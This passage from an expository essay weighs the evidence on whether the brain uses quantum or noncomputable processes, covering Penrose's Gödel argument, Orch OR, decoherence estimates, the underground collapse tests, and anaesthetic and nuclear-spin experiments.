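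The bold and modest forms are better supported. Established theories have passed a vast number of tests, and physicists calculate their predictions on ordinary computers. This evidence is slightly biased, because physicists can test a law only by calculating what it predicts, so they might be slow to discover one with noncomputable consequences. They also have no complete theory of quantum gravity, and the theorems of Gandy and of Arrighi and Dowek do not cover continuous fields. But these gaps are not evidence of an exception, and none of the proposed exceptions has experimental support.

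Nayebi groups the usual objections to hypercomputers into two kinds. The first is that the design requires something infinite, and the second is that nobody can say how to build it from the physics it relies on. He considers the second kind weaker because it makes a machine unlikely in the near future without ruling it out. Proposals that rely on unknown physics, such as Penrose's idea that gravity introduces a noncomputable process into the brain, are therefore harder to refute than a machine that needs infinite precision. But they need evidence that the unknown physics exists and affects what neurons do.

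## Whether the brain uses quantum or noncomputable processes

Roger Penrose began looking for a noncomputable process in the brain because of an argument about mathematics, not because of neuroscientific observations. He believes mathematicians can recognise truths that no program could reach. Known physics does not seem to allow such an ability, so he proposed new physics and a place for it inside neurons. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 reply to Penrose, Aaronson rejects most of this but credits him with naming a physical property that would make brains different from every existing computer, which almost no other AI sceptic has done.

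### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas published the argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in books of 1989 and 1994. It uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory that meets the conditions of the first one cannot prove its own consistency. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose a program F lists exactly the mathematical statements that some mathematician can establish.
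2. The mathematician knows that their own reasoning is consistent, so they know that F is consistent.
3. "F is consistent" is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. By Gödel's theorem, F does not list it.
4. The mathematician has therefore established a statement that F does not list.
5. This contradicts step 1, so no such program exists.

Critics mostly reject step 2, which requires the mathematician's reasoning to be consistent and the mathematician to know that F in particular is consistent. F might be billions of lines long, and a mathematician who read it might not recognise it as a description of their own reasoning, let alone see that it never produces a contradiction.

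Mathematicians also make mistakes about consistency. In 1932, Alonzo Church published a system of logic that two of his students proved inconsistent three years later. Aaronson would bet heavily that ordinary arithmetic is consistent and thinks standard set theory seems to be, but he has no idea whether set theory with one especially strong axiom added is consistent. These are guesses from experience, and Gödel's theorem does not stop a program from guessing in the same way. Turing made much the same point in his paper on the Turing test, arguing that there is no reason to demand that a machine be infallible when people aren't.

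Even an ideal mathematician who makes no errors may be unable to vouch for their own reasoning, so defenders may not save the argument by replying that it is about such a mathematician. For example, Lucas would contradict himself by asserting the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence," though anyone else can see that it is true. This limit on Lucas doesn't show that everyone else's brain is noncomputable.

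In 2016, according to Aaronson, Penrose suggested setting Gödel aside and arguing from evolution. An algorithm for producing mathematical truths would not have helped our ancestors escape predators, he argued, so natural selection must have given people a general capacity for understanding, which he says is not algorithmic. The last step is weak, because a general capacity could also be an algorithm. Developers now train general-purpose programs that can do mathematics.

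AI systems running on ordinary digital hardware have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs weaken the claim that mathematical discovery at the highest level needs noncomputable insight, unless the systems somehow got that insight from the human proofs in their training data. The proofs don't refute the logic of the Gödel argument, because a program could already, given enough time, list every theorem that follows from the standard axioms, and Lucas and Penrose were concerned with how people know that those axioms are consistent. The best remaining candidate for noncomputable insight is the choice of new axioms, where it is hard to tell mathematicians' judgement from well-informed guessing.

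### A scale for the evidence

If the mathematical argument fails, the case that the brain uses quantum or noncomputable processes has to come from experiments. Claims about "quantum brains" range from obvious to extraordinary, so it helps to grade them on one scale.

| Level | What someone would have to show | Case it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum effect in tissue | Something in living tissue that classical physics cannot explain | None |
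| Effect on neural firing | The effect changes whether or when neurons fire | Part of the uncopyable-brain case |
| Quantum computation | The brain uses superposition or entanglement to work something out | Quantum-speed-up case, if there is no classical shortcut |
| Hypercomputation | The brain computes something that no Turing machine can | Noncomputable-brain case |

Every brain depends on quantum mechanics at the lowest level, because all chemical bonds do. The transistors in a laptop also depend on quantum mechanics, but the laptop is still a classical computer. Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006), in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, compare the brain to a bird's wing. Quantum mechanics explains how the atoms in a feather bond, but flight can be explained without it.

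A single quantum event can start a nerve signal, at least in the eye, because the retina can respond to individual photons. A simulation can treat the photon's arrival as a random input with known probabilities. Aaronson's proposal about uncopyable quantum states requires this kind of amplification of quantum events, but it also requires states to which nobody can assign probabilities.

The step up to quantum computation is much larger. If brains used it, one sign would be a task that people do quickly and classical computers can't. Litt and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that brains can factor large numbers quickly or do anything similar. A quantum algorithm also might not help with problems of everyday size. For example, a method that takes 9,000 × n⁷ steps needs fewer steps than one that takes 2ⁿ when n is large, but more for every n from 2 to 53.

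### Orch OR

The best-known theory of a quantum brain is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, which Penrose developed in the 1990s with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. It concerns microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. Their walls consist of a protein called tubulin. The theory combines several claims:

- Tubulin proteins can be in superpositions of slightly different shapes, and large numbers of them together perform a quantum computation.
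- Gravity ends each superposition. A mass in two places at once would curve space in two ways at once, and Penrose argues that this is unstable.
- The result of this collapse is not random, and no program could calculate it.
- The results influence how neurons behave, and each collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

These claims are largely independent. Microtubules could perform quantum computation even if gravity had nothing to do with collapse. That would support the quantum-speed-up case but not the noncomputable-brain case. Gravity could also cause collapse everywhere in nature without affecting thought.

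Penrose's formula for how long a superposition lasts is

τ = ħ/E,

where E is the gravitational energy needed to separate the two arrangements of mass. More tubulins in superposition mean a larger E and a faster collapse. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report that Hameroff and Penrose originally chose a time of 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. This requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins.

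Only the claim that collapse is noncomputable would contradict the bold form of the physical Church-Turing thesis, and it is the least developed. The formula gives a time for the collapse but doesn't specify which outcome occurs. The physicist Lajos Diósi independently reached a similar formula and added equations for the collapse, in which the outcomes are random with probabilities that a program can calculate. An experiment that confirmed Diósi's version would therefore not be evidence for hypercomputation.

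Litt and colleagues also object that microtubules occur throughout the plant and animal kingdoms, so the theory has to explain why carrots don't perform quantum computation and why some species are more intelligent than others.

### How long quantum states could last

A quantum computation works only while its parts remain isolated from their surroundings. If a particle bounces off an object differently depending on where the object is, the particle carries away information about the object's position. A superposition of positions then stops having any observable effect. This process is called decoherence. Warm, wet tissue is full of moving particles that can cause it.

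Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly decoherence would destroy a superposition in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. In a superposition of firing and not firing, each of these ions would be on both sides of the membrane, about 10 nanometres apart. One collision is enough to reveal which side an ion is on, which ends the superposition. With a million ions, the superposition would last only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. With a single ion, it would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, still far less than the millisecond or so that firing takes.

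For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a disturbance carrying about 1,000 units of charge that travels along the tube. If a kink were in a superposition of two places at least 24 nanometres apart, a single nearby ion would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The kink takes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to travel along a short microtubule, about five million times longer.

In 2002, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had not modelled Orch OR. They agreed that a neuron is unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing. But in Orch OR, the atomic nuclei in a tubulin protein are displaced by only about a femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres), roughly the size of a nucleus. The decoherence time in Tegmark's formula is inversely proportional to this distance, so replacing his 24 nanometres with one femtometre multiplies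 the time by 24 million, to about two microseconds. After correcting for tubulin's electrical properties, they got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They estimated that the time would be 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, long enough for Orch OR, if ordered water and a gel of the protein actin shield the microtubules.

They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes quantum states last longer at higher temperatures, when the opposite should happen. A later paper, *Quantum Models of Mind*, argues that a similar criticism by Hameroff and Tuszyński contained a mistake about temperature.

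I think the reply is right that Tegmark's figure doesn't apply directly to Orch OR, but it leaves unclear how a neuron could respond to a difference of a femtometre, about a hundred-thousandth of the width of an atom. Two versions of a protein that differ by so little would behave almost identically in any chemical reaction. The longest estimates also depend on shielding that nobody has demonstrated. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review of the field, finds no empirical support for long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature.

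Since 2014, Hameroff and Penrose have allowed for much faster collapses. According to Ma and Wang, a collapse every 10⁻⁷ seconds would need coherence to last only that long, but it would involve about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in ten thousand of those in the brain. Ma and Wang consider coherence times of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds reasonable, citing experiments in which microtubules held energy from light for about 10⁻⁸ seconds. But a molecule can hold energy long after it has lost coherence, so these experiments don't measure how long coherence lasts.

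Tegmark also argues more generally that any quantum system in the brain would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. This does not rule out quantum computation, because a quantum computer only has to stay isolated until it finishes, and laboratory ones also pass their results to ordinary electronics. But long computations also need error correction. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing several copies, but the no-cloning theorem rules this out for unknown quantum states. Engineers instead use elaborate arrangements of entangled qubits, and Litt and colleagues think it implausible that anything similar evolved.

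### Testing gravitational collapse underground

In Diósi's equations, collapse constantly jostles every particle, and jostled charged particles emit faint radiation. The amount depends on R₀, the size of the region over which each particle's mass is spread. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation. Physicists can follow an idea of Penrose's and set R₀ equal to the distance over which an atomic nucleus spreads out in a crystal, which leaves the theory with no adjustable numbers.

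Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for the radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory, beneath a mountain in Italy. They ran a germanium detector, surrounded by copper and lead, for about 62 days. In the energy range they analysed, it registered 576 events, compared with 506 expected from known radioactivity. For germanium, R₀ would be about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, and the number of additional events should then have been

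1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ / (5 × 10⁻¹²)³ ≈ 144,000.

R₀ must be more than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times the value for germanium, so the result rules out this version of the theory.

*Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same physicists, corrects a common exaggeration of this result. The experiment tested Diósi's equations combined with Penrose's choice of R₀. It did not test Penrose's formula for the collapse time, because Penrose has no equations for how collapse happens and so does not predict radiation. Diósi's equations also remain consistent with the data if R₀ is large enough. The best limit now comes from XENONnT, a liquid-xenon dark-matter detector, which raised the minimum R₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

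This is a problem for Orch OR if Diósi's equations are right. Hagan and colleagues' version of the theory treats the mass as concentrated in nuclei that move by about their own width. If each nucleus's mass is instead spread over a region wider than an atom, moving it by a femtometre hardly changes the mass distribution. By my estimate, E falls by more than ten orders of magnitude, so a collapse that was supposed to take 25 milliseconds would take at least eight years. Larger changes in the protein's shape would speed up the collapse, but they would also speed up decoherence. Penrose can avoid the problem by rejecting Diósi's equations, but Orch OR then has no detailed account of collapse to test.

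### Microtubules and anaesthetics

Hameroff's evidence for the theory comes largely from anaesthesia. He argues that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by binding to tubulin and disrupting its quantum states. Litt and colleagues reply that researchers now have well-supported explanations of anaesthesia based on ion channels in the brain. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* answers that decades of such research have not produced a unified explanation.

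Some laboratory results show that microtubules interact with light in unusual ways. In 2023, Aarat Kalra and colleagues measured how far energy travels between molecules of tryptophan, a component of tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the average distance as 6.6 nanometres in a solution of microtubules, 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate added and 5.8 with isoflurane. A single unit of tubulin is about 8 nanometres long, so on average the energy travelled less than the length of one unit, but Orch OR requires billions of units to act together.

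In 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported superradiance in networks of tens of thousands of tryptophan molecules. Kurian's estimate of the brain's computing capacity relies on this collective emission of light. The molecules fluoresced more efficiently when tubulin was assembled into microtubules. The effect is real, but it isn't computation, and the experiments were not done in a living brain. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes testing whether anaesthetics weaken the effect, which is so far only a prediction.

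Real microtubules are also less orderly than theoretical ones. *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) calculates that superradiant coherence can extend across a whole perfect lattice, but breaks up into small patches when the model includes irregularities in the molecules' positions or energies.

The most widely cited animal experiment is in Khan, Huang and colleagues' *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). They repeatedly gave eight rats isoflurane and timed how long each took to stop righting itself when turned on its back. After an injection of epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average. The people timing them did not know which rats had received the drug.

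However, every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats could have been getting used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this accounted for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over a longer series of sessions. In a later series, those four slowed by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as the treated rats after their injections. At that rate, rats would slow by 72 seconds over the 16 days that the team used for its estimate, enough to account for the whole effect.

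Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study of mice broadly replicated the result with other drugs that act on microtubules. *Conscious active inference II*, whose author runs the laboratory behind the rat experiment, calls this a dramatic confirmation. The evidence from people is mixed. Breast cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising drugs needed more opioids during surgery, but their heart rates and doses of anaesthetic did not differ significantly.

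Even if the drugs do change sensitivity to anaesthetics, none of these experiments measured a quantum state. Microtubules transport materials inside neurons, so a drug that alters them could affect anaesthesia in classical ways. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group reports that vibrations in microtubules can alter the firing of cultured neurons, but this effect could also be classical. Ma and Wang note that other researchers still need to establish whether the vibrations are stable, reproducible and quantum in the way Orch OR requires.

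### Nuclear spins

In 2015, the physicist Matthew Fisher suggested instead that the spins of phosphorus nuclei store quantum information in Posner molecules, which are clusters of calcium and phosphate. Spin is a quantum property that makes some atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets, and their surroundings disturb it much less than the position of an ion. Two entangled clusters could enter different neurons and release their calcium at the same time, making the neurons fire together.

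Nobody has observed entangled spins in Posner molecules, in a test tube or in an animal. Fisher and colleagues calculated that the spins might stay coherent for seconds or longer, but several later studies, including one from 2025, suggest that the molecules are less symmetrical than such long coherence requires or take a different form.

Experimenters can look for effects of nuclear spin by comparing isotopes, versions of an element with different nuclei but nearly identical chemistry. Ma and Wang describe three such tests:

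- **Xenon.** In a 2018 experiment on mice, xenon was a weaker anaesthetic if its nuclei had spin.
- **Lithium.** In a 2020 study, two isotopes had different effects on hyperactive animals. Lithium-7 is about a sixth heavier than lithium-6, though, and the mass could matter as well as the spin.
- **Calcium.** Also in 2020, researchers deepened anaesthesia in mice by removing calcium from fluid in the brain. Adding calcium reversed this equally well whether or not its nuclei had spin, which counts against Fisher's proposal.

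The xenon result is the most interesting, because the isotopes differ very little in mass. If other laboratories confirm it, a quantum property of a nucleus can change how well an anaesthetic works, and therefore how neurons behave. But the effect wouldn't require Posner molecules or quantum computation. Some chemical reactions involve pairs of molecules that each have an unpaired electron, and nearby nuclear spins can change how often the pair reacts. A classical simulation could include this as a slightly different reaction rate.

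Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez claimed more direct evidence in 2022. They used a brain scanner to detect signals that followed the heartbeat in people who were awake, and interpreted these as a sign of entanglement between nuclear spins. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, accepts this as direct evidence of a large entangled state. According to a published comment on the experiment, blood flow and brain movement could produce similar signals, and small changes in the scanner settings can create or remove them. Kerskens and López-Pérez say that their controls were adequate. Ma and Wang report that nobody had published an independent replication as of April 2026.

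### Where the findings fall on the scale

| Finding | Highest level reached | Case it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Retina responds to single photons | Effect on neural firing | One condition of the uncopyable-brain case |
| Superradiance and energy transfer in microtubules | Quantum effect, but outside a living brain | None |
| Microtubule drugs change anaesthesia | None, since nobody measured a quantum effect | Fine-detail case, if confirmed |
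| Xenon isotopes differ as anaesthetics | Effect on neural firing, if confirmed | Fine-detail case, weakly |
| Lithium isotopes differ in animals | Effect on neural firing, if spin is the cause | Fine-detail case, weakly |
| Calcium isotopes do not differ | None | None |
| Heartbeat signals in brain scans | Quantum effect in tissue, disputed | None |
| Underground tests of collapse | None, since they did not involve tissue | None |

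Nothing in the table amounts to quantum computation. If the microtubule findings hold up, they will mostly support the fine-detail case, because a brain simulation might then have to include microtubules as well as synapses. Ma and Wang estimate that the brain contains about 10¹⁹ tubulins. Updating each of them ten million times a second would take 10²⁶ operations a second, a hundred billion times Carlsmith's central estimate. Training compute has recently grown 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate an increase of this size would take about 20 years.

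Even a working quantum computer in the brain would not perform hypercomputation, so finding one would not show that the brain is noncomputable. That claim would still depend on a new law of physics, and people's behaviour gives no hint of one. Aaronson sees no evidence that brains can efficiently solve even hard computable problems, such as finding the best route through a large number of cities, let alone problems that no program can solve.
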